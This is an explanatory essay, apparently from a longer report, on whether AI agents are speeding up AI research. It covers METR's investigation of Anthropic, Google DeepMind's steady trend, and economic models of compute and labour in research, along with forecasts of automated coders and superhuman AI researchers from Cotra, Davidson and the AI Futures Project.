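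These projects date from early 2026, and agents have improved a great deal since. According to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded on 76 per cent of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and the then unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic measured both results itself and published them days after filing to go public, but speed is easy to verify, and a speedup that large is unlikely to be a matter of interpretation.

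### METR's investigation of Anthropic

None of this shows that AI companies are making faster progress overall. An engineer may write code much faster but then wait for a training run, or spend the saved time on something unimportant. METR therefore looked for the effect in a whole company's results.

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The staff saw test scores of unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, and data on the efficiency of training methods, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

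Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into a single index, its own version of one that Epoch AI maintains. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company therefore made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. Taking other evidence into account, METR estimated that the speed-up was about twofold on well-specified tasks and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

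METR had not expected this. It had reasoned that because progress depends on growing compute and has diminishing returns, a marked acceleration would require a remarkable increase in some other input.

The 1.9 depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for why the all-developer figure is lower. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to standard tests than its competitors' models.

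Estimates also depend on whether they include unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included models the public had not seen, whose training ended between July and October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, adds that someone looking only at public models can still argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from a single jump when Mythos appeared.

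METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This is the strongest evidence so far that making design easier can speed up AI development. But compute still matters. Training compute kept growing, and agents and experiments also use compute. Some of Anthropic's fast-growing spending on compute went to running the agents that did the design work.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2. AI would then be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR called the 80 per cent figure highly uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

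It found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. However, its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information arrived, and it was not confident in its final view. Finding no bottleneck also doesn't imply that progress will keep accelerating. Economists have tried to work out whether it will by modeling the feedback between AI and research.

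The score could exaggerate improvement because it relies on tasks whose answers a computer can verify. In Epoch AI's own data, the measures that accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train a model by grading its answers automatically. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to grade. However, METR thought the index had sometimes understated the growth in what models could do in practice.

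Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential and cut more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would increase the danger by helping competitors go faster. That is a fair point, but the cuts mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement.

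There are reasons both to trust METR and to be careful. It has criticised Anthropic openly. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. However, METR depends on AI companies for access, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could reduce that access.

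### Why staff report twelvefold gains

Anthropic's employees described a far larger effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, which people answered with little thought. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The answers are also doubtful because programmers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

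The meaning of "12 times as productive" is also unclear. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research strictly defined an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Under that definition, the company would be equally willing to keep its AI or give it up for employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered a true fourfold gain very unlikely. An employee answering a quick poll may have been thinking only of coding.

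Even if an estimate of a twelvefold speedup on some tasks is accurate, the whole project may be less than twice as fast. Suppose a researcher spends ten days writing code and then waits ten days for a training run. If AI makes the writing 12 times as fast, the project takes just under 11 days instead of 20, a speedup of about 1.8 times. The researcher could start other projects while waiting, but those would need their own computers.

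Anthropic's figures for code should be treated with the same caution. In the second quarter of 2026 its engineers contributed eight times as many lines per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and ignores quality. Kwa (2026), a lead author of METR's time-horizon paper, argued that the increase still implies that each researcher achieves more than twice as much, if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. For example, if a researcher's output is proportional to the square root of the code written multiplied by the square root of everything else the researcher does, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times the output. The gain is smaller if code plays a smaller role or if agents write wordier code. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with him.

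### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in its own work and found no significant one, according to a company report covered by the technology news site Decrypt in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of model abilities kept rising at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend on some measures, which the company attributed to more compute and to investment in its organisation.

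In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression. He said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He gave no measurement, so his remark should count for less than the October report, though both could be true.

AI may be contributing to progress even if the trend is steady. Suppose useful ideas have become 30 per cent harder to find, and AI has made researchers 30 per cent more productive. The index would then rise at its old pace, but it would have slowed without AI. METR's comparison with Anthropic's past has the same limitation, because nobody observed Anthropic without agents over the same period. METR had to judge what else had changed to estimate what AI contributed.

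Anthropic and Google DeepMind also started from different positions. METR suspected that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 had been unusually slow. If so, part of its acceleration is a return to a normal pace, and a company that had kept a normal pace throughout would show a smaller change. The lower estimate of 1.4 for models from all developers fits this explanation. The two companies also use different indices, and Anthropic may have been quicker to hand work to agents.

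These findings do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that in late 2026 AI was speeding up progress at one leading company, probably by anything from a small amount to a factor of two or three, while at another the effect was too small to see in the overall trend. OpenAI, the third of the largest developers, says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher, which it aims to have by March 2028, but that goal is not evidence of how fast the company is moving now.

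### What people still do

At Anthropic, engineers mostly direct agents and review what the agents write. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

The 1956 split of effort in large programs was 10 per cent coding, 40 per cent specifications and 50 per cent testing. On those figures, a team would be only 1.1 times as productive if agents did all the coding and nothing else. If they also did all the testing, it would be 2.5 times as productive. For a tenfold gain, they would have to do three quarters of the specifying as well. The percentages are seventy years old and vary from project to project, but coding's small share explains how AI can write most of a company's code without making the company many times faster.

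Agents can do some of the specifying. Anthropic's 76 per cent success rate was for tasks that engineers had described only loosely, so the agents must have filled in many details correctly. A café owner can now ask for a fair staff rota and get a working program within minutes, including a rule for when two people want the same Saturday off. The owner still has to notice the rule and decide whether it is fair. Brooks doubted that clients could know what they wanted before trying an early version, and agents make early versions very easy to produce. A client can look at five in an afternoon, which saves a lot of design effort but takes up the client's time.

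Reviewing is a harder limit to remove, because it grows with the amount of code. Suppose a change takes one engineer four hours to write and another an hour to review. If agents reduce the writing time to almost nothing, a team that still reviews everything can make about five times as many changes in the same working hours, and faster agents will not raise that number. If reviewers reject half of all submissions, including resubmissions, each accepted change takes two reviews on average, and the gain falls to about two and a half times.

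A company can avoid this limit by reviewing less or by having other models do the reviewing. That works well where mistakes do little harm or a computer can detect them. It is riskier for software like Direct File, where errors got past extensive testing and a wrong answer ends up on someone's tax return. Models trained on similar text may also overlook the same mistakes, so a second model is a less independent reviewer than an engineer from another team.

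People have to make some decisions with no way to test them first. A research leader who commits a large share of a company's computers to one training method will never see what the alternative would have produced. METR's own investigation was also work of this kind. Its staff had extraordinary access and free use of advanced models, but they still disagreed about how to combine ambiguous evidence.

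## If design becomes cheap, does computing power become the limit?

If AI agents take over most of the design work at an AI company, the company will still have to test its ideas and train its models, and writing the code for a training run faster doesn't make the run itself shorter. Progress could then depend mainly on the supply of computing power, unless the company can use the agents' labour to get by with less of it.

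### The work that stays slow

The researcher who codes 12 times as fast but still has to wait for a training run illustrates a rule that the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967. If a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

Suppose a team spends 80 per cent of a project's time writing and checking code, and 20 per cent waiting for experiments. If agents make the writing and checking 100 times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.008, or 0.208, of the original time, which makes it about 4.8 times faster. Making the coding a million times faster would raise that only to about 5. With agents, the team spends nearly all its time waiting, so halving the length of experiments would almost double its pace. Without agents, the same change would have cut the project's time by a tenth.

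In the Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as predicting that an automated researcher will do roughly 50 times as much work a week as a person, because it thinks faster and works around the clock. If coding alone became 50 times faster, this project as a whole would be 4.6 times faster.

Amdahl's formula assumes that the team runs the same experiments as before. With cheap labour and scarce computing power, a sensible team would change its methods. For example, it might use a month of agents' time to analyse old results and avoid one test that needs a lot of computing power. How much this helps depends on how easily labour can replace computing power.

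### Ten times the labour, the same computers

Economists describe this with a production function, the kind of equation that Hanson found missing from Moravec's forecast. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard one for AI research:

research effort = [*γK*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

*K* is the compute available for research and *L* is the research labour, from people or AI. The weight *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one can replace the other. Compute and labour are complements if *σ* is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. At exactly 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*) instead.

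When *γ* is one half and there is one unit of each input, effort is 1. Suppose labour then rises to 10 units while compute stays at one. With *σ* at 0.5, the inner exponent is −1, and effort is 1/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 1.8. With *σ* at 1, effort is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. With *σ* at 2, the inner exponent is 0.5, and effort is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
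|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | just under 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 2,550 |

(Amdahl's formula is the case where *σ* is 0.5, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 instead of two halves.)

A company with ten times the labour would do reasonably well in any of the three cases. With 10,000 times as much, the outcome depends almost entirely on the elasticity, and that much labour may be realistic. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model needs about 500,000 to do a day of research. That is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, while such companies employ thousands of people. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that models become as good as expert researchers without costing more to run, and that OpenAI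 stops serving customers.

### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity, *σ*, from what companies buy. Over the past decade compute has become much cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace people with computers should respond by buying far more compute per employee. In their model, if wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs multiplies its compute per employee by 2^*σ*, which is about 1.4 if *σ* is 0.5 and 4 if *σ* is 2.

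The data cover 27 firm-years (one company in one year) from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from published accounts where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. Compute prices were the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

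They had no such source for research compute, so they estimated it for every company and year by adding up the training compute of the company's known models and dividing by three. They took that ratio from a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024.

The first version of the analysis gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The second version replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

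The two versions give such different answers because one uses the price of a single operation and the other uses the price of a full-scale experiment. Operations became cheaper, and companies bought many more of them per employee, as they would if compute were replacing people. But models grew faster than chips became cheaper, so full-scale experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as they would if they could not do without them.

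Chip prices fell and models grew over the same years, so the records contain hardly any cases where one changed without the other. Whitfill and Wu's method also relies on an invented figure of one third to estimate research compute. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies about 27 times as much research compute as their method does. Even an error that large would not change the elasticities if the true proportion were constant, but if the proportion changed over time, both results could be wrong. The second result is especially fragile because a fixed third means that every company had enough research compute for exactly one third of a full-scale experiment in every year, so the data could never have shown a company cutting back on experiments as they became more expensive.

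Whitfill and Wu note that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the answer. This is weak evidence against it, because they had calculated research compute from training compute. A better reason for doubt is that the estimate of 2.58 falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, if compute is priced differently. The second version's estimate stays near or below zero in every check they tried.

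An experiment would be more informative than any of this. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest that a company could give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more compute and compare their progress, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheap alternative is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

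### Ideas that get harder to find

Research can slow down even when nobody is short of computers, because people find the easy improvements first. Chipmakers kept up the doublings of Moore's law, but each one took more design effort than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb showed that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

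Jones had proposed a simple model of this in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI methods, meaning how little compute they need for a given result, and *L* the number of researchers. Then, up to a constant:

yearly growth rate of *A* = *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

The exponent *λ* measures how much extra researchers help, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both are 1, doubling efficiency halves its growth rate unless the number of researchers also doubles.

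Automation changes the model because better methods also let the same chips run more AI researchers. If *L* grows in step with *A*, the growth rate becomes *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Progress then accelerates if the ratio *λ*/*β*, which economists call the returns to research, is above 1, and slows if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of this ratio by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI. The estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the areas the 90 per cent interval extends well below 1.

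Averaging the three areas gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. With those values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

That *λ* is suspiciously high. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas in the large open-source projects described earlier, doubling the team raised output by only about half. Halving both *λ* and *β* would leave the returns to research unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would then take about 32 months.

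The estimates also come from years when compute was growing very fast. Some improvements, such as the transformer, give most of their benefit only in large training runs, so part of the measured return to research may come from the growth in compute. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make the true ratio lower when compute is fixed. They also list errors in the other direction, such as leaving out improvements made after the main training run. Their 17-month estimate does not account for shortages of compute or data.

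### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and six colleagues looked for a condition that can be checked against current data. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as AI progress that keeps getting faster even if nobody adds people or computers. A company can progress very quickly without meeting this condition, as long as it keeps adding both.

Their condition follows one improvement around the loop:

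1. Suppose methods become 1 per cent more efficient. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic adapted for its own models, that adds about 0.065 points to the next model.
2. The better model makes research more productive by some percentage, which nobody has measured directly.
3. More research effort makes methods more efficient again. Efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so 1 per cent more effort brings about 1 per cent more efficiency.

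For the loop to strengthen itself, the 0.065 points gained in the first step must increase research effort by more than 1 per cent in the second, or about 15 per cent for each full point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had raised its research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent a point. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain with another model, Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated, which would make the true figure lower.

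However, the 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those points would have been worth 19 per cent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is just as uncertain. It depends on efficiency tripling each year, but Ho's more recent best guess was tenfold. That would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9. If efficiency doubled each year, the low end of Ho's range, the threshold would be 24 per cent. Research inputs may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency gains did not speed up to match,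 the returns to research are lower and the threshold is higher.

Even a company that crosses the threshold may soon fall below it again. If the code that runs a model on its chips already uses half of their capacity, agents can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, in which agents quickly use up the improvements that are easy to test and then depend on those that are harder to test.

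### The case that compute will be scarce

Ramez Naam, whose 2014 argument from diminishing returns appeared earlier, judged in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself (Naam 2026, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*). The chart he used to show the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but the 15 and 9 per cent figures differ by a factor of only 1.7.

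A gap of Naam's size appears if the fourfold gain applies only to staff, not to the rest of research. Companies that spend well put more money into the inputs that add more, so an input's share of the budget is a rough guide to its importance. Staff made up 28 per cent of research costs at Z.ai, the Chinese developer. With an elasticity of 1, a fourfold gain for staff would multiply research effort by 4^0.28, or about 1.5. That is 2.5 per cent a point, a sixth of the threshold. Scarce compute therefore weakens the loop even before it becomes a hard limit.

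Naam argues in part that design isn't cheap yet. He cites OpenAI's records of its research tasks from the first seven months of 2026. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time, and they were 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes. General test scores would have suggested a limit of about four hours for one of the company's models. Naam concedes that the tests and the research involve different tasks, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on forecasts that treat test results as a measure of real research.

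The evidence is also changing quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. METR reported an estimated speed-up of roughly twofold at Anthropic less than six weeks after Naam argued that there was no sign of faster progress. The estimate weakens Naam's argument for at least one company.

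His argument about resources does not depend on how good agents are today. As Noahpinion summarises it, diminishing returns mean faster progress will take exponentially more compute and money. Running more agents at once may not avoid this. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that extra agents mostly solve the same problems sooner, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly.

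Automated researchers also need computers to run on. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as many tasks that all have to get done, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between them. When AI models learn new tasks, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more work, so each task gets less compute. Acceleration therefore requires AI models to need less compute to run as well as become more capable. Tadepalli estimates that capability is improving at more than three times the necessary rate, but efficiency at only 1.07 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the simulations only reflect the spread of published estimates. The figure is probably too high, since his model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training.

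Experiments may be the tightest limit. If a company cannot tell from small tests what will work in a large model, a fixed stock of chips limits how many useful experiments it can run, whether it has a thousand researchers or a million. A large training run can also last three months or more, and a new method does little for the next generation of researchers until somebody has trained a model with it. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can shoot up without limit only if the time taken by each cycle of improvement rapidly approaches zero.

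Companies have avoided the limit so far by buying more chips, but they cannot keep raising spending at the present rate for long. If the cost of a training run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, it will rise from $1 billion to about $525 billion in five years. Once budgets stop growing, training compute will grow only as fast as chips improve, which is about 50% a year instead of fivefold. Electricity supply and politics could slow this growth sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

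METR found no sign of a compute bottleneck at Anthropic, but thezvi notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional post by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports the objection that Anthropic's gains seem to come from its spending on compute, which is growing even faster than the gains. Some of that spending pays for experiments and agents, so the objection could hold even though METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute.

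### Getting by with fewer computers

Researchers can run more tests on a fixed amount of compute by trying ideas on small models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. This alone does not remove the limit, because the number of tests still depends on the number of chips. But if researchers also learned to halve the size of a reliable test every year, they could double the number of tests each year without buying more chips.

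Developers can already predict some things from small training runs. Before it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI accurately forecast the model's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI had already chosen that design, and it is harder to predict which of a hundred new ideas will still help at full size, because the ranking of two designs can change as they grow. Chan and colleagues think better extrapolation is plausible but that nobody has the data to say how far it can go.

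Agents could also save compute by choosing experiments more carefully. If one idea in ten works, a company runs ten tests for each success. Better judgement that raised the share to one in four would produce two and a half times as many successes on the same computers. Perfect judgement would produce ten times the original number, and more thinking could not improve on that. Some evidence suggests that models are acquiring this judgement. Anthropic compared models' choices of what to do next in a research project with those of its own researchers. Mythos Preview's choices were better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

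Cheaper training methods don't let a company run more experiments if it spends the saving on a larger model. Halving the cost of training also halves the cost of an experiment, but a model that is effectively twice as large needs experiments that are effectively twice as large. The company gains more from methods that avoid new training runs, such as repeatedly improving an existing model or giving it better tools.

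The last option is to make more chips, and AI can help with that too. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* considers three feedback loops and gives rough, judgement-based odds that each could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 per cent for better software, 65 per cent for better chip designs and 80 per cent for producing more chips. The loops with the best odds are also the slowest, because a company can use a better training method as soon as it has tested it, but a chip factory takes years to build.

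## How should a forecast allow for engineering effort?

A forecaster who starts from a compute trend also has to estimate how quickly people, or agents working for them, will turn compute into a working system. Moravec and Kurzweil allowed little additional time for that work. Later forecasters have tried to account for it, but their forecasts still differ by decades.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which includes the estimate of 10⁴¹ operations for evolution, works in three steps:

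1. Estimate how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train an AI that transforms the economy. Cotra took several comparisons with living things, from what one brain computes by adulthood to the whole of evolution, and gave each a weight.
2. Lower that requirement as methods improve. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three years, up to a limit.
3. Find the year in which somebody could afford the training run, given cheaper chips and larger budgets.

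The median date was around 2050. Design effort enters only in the second step, as a smooth curve whose steepness matters a great deal. The requirement falls 16-fold in a decade if it halves every two and a half years, but about 33,000-fold if it halves every eight months, as Ho's team later estimated for language models.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, attacked the method in a 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the compute a machine needs depends on its design, so we can infer little from the brain's operations about a machine that works differently. In his view, the decisive inventions might come at any time and change the requirement by any amount, and forecasters ignore this difficulty when they assume that the requirement halves steadily. He also pointed out that forecasters tend to predict human-level AI about thirty years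 from whenever they are writing, and that Cotra had done the same.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra did the work, replied that the forecast was more useful as a rough limit than as a description of how AI would be built. If a known kind of training would work with enough compute, somebody will eventually be able to afford it, and a better invention can only bring the date forward. That answers Yudkowsky's point about surprises, but it assumes that a large enough search can replace a missing design, which people who see design as the bottleneck doubt.

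In 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to transform the economy. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. That isn't her forecast, but no change in chip prices could explain a move from 2050 to even considering 2027.

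### Davidson's model of automated research

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, replaced Cotra's smooth curve with a model of the research behind it. The model uses *effective compute*, or compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a company doubles its chips and halves the compute its methods need, effective compute grows fourfold.

In the model, each task in the economy, including those in AI research, has a threshold of effective compute above which AI can do it. When a training run passes a threshold, AI takes over that task and researchers move to the remaining tasks. Research speeds up, methods and chips improve faster, and training runs reach the next thresholds sooner. The model reduces these gains because ideas get harder to find and because researchers also need compute for experiments.

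Davidson guessed that AI able to do every task would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them (weighted by economic value). His median estimate of the time between the two was roughly three years, though he gave about a one in four chance that it would be less than one year. His forecast allows the pace of engineering to change, which Cotra's did not, but it needs many more guesses, including the 10,000-fold figure, which nobody had measured.

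### AI 2027 and the model that followed

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI codes better than the best engineers by March 2027 and takes over AI research later that year. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped estimate the scenario's dates, thought superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

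Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, followed the scenario with a mathematical model at the end of 2025. Three of its quantities stand for the work of research:

- *Coding labour* is what engineers and agents together can write.
- *Experiment compute* limits how many of their ideas they can test. Together with coding labour it determines how many experiments the company completes.
- *Research taste* is skill at choosing experiments, so it determines how much the company learns from each one.

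In the model, research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by research taste. If taste doubles, a company learns twice as much from the same chips. This is the main way to make up for a shortage of compute. AI replaces the researchers it can outperform, so average taste rises slowly at first, while AI replaces only the weakest, and faster once everybody relies on AI's judgement.

The first milestone is the *automated coder*, reached when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes a simpler calculation that gives similar dates. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, subtracts 1 so that no speed-up counts as zero, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a fixed rate. The AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's estimates as a twofold speed-up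 at the time, a doubling every five months, and a 20-fold speed-up at the milestone. On those estimates, the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

Changing one number at a time shows how much each matters:

| Assumption changed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Speed-up today is fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported | September 2027 |
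| Speed-up today is 1.2-fold | May 2029 |
| Speed-up today is 1.04-fold, about the least Kokotajlo thinks possible | Spring 2030 |
| Milestone needs a 32-fold speed-up | September 2028 |

Raising the final target by more than half delays the forecast date by less than four months, because exponential growth makes up the difference quickly. Uncertainty about how much AI helps engineers *now* changes the date by more than two and a half years, and METR's trials with programmers did not settle that question.

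Research taste matters more once coding is automated. The AI Futures Project assumes that the best researchers get about four times as much from the same experiments as median researchers do. Its members disagree about how fast AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. Kokotajlo's median estimate of that rate is 3, while Lifland's is 2.3, which he raised from 2.1 after early results from a test of research judgement. The project had earlier identified this rate as the main reason the two disagree about how quickly progress would accelerate after coding is automated.

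The August version also began to count the time needed to train a model with each new method, which made very fast acceleration less likely. The team still assumes data improves in proportion to methods. Lifland thinks modelling data separately would make the forecast dates slightly later, which seems right given how much skilled work goes into training environments.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses deliberately cautious assumptions. It leaves out the complete automation of coding and the superhuman taste that drive the larger model. Its median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research is late 2032, and most simulations still give at least a thousandfold gain in efficiency by 2035.

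### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026. In August it moved slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo felt more confident because three forecasting methods gave nearly the same answer.

Then METR published its findings on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress there was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speedup by November. If half of normal progress comes from growing compute, and that half did not speed up, a 1.7-fold gain overall means that methods improved 2.4 times as fast as normal.

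The team now expects a *superhuman AI researcher*, which would make human researchers unnecessary to the company, at some point in 2027. It reached that date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
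| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, since most of these methods rely on what happened at one company over about a year. Three methods had also agreed in August, shortly before the forecast changed. A further problem with the last row is that it keeps only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up, which were rare and so reflect unusual settings of the model. If the real speed-up had a cause that the model leaves out, these simulations match the data for the wrong reason. Adding the requirement that the speed-up be only 1.2-fold in May 2026 makes the date later.

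Other forecasters changed their estimates less. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Lifland's own median had been about 2030. All the project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

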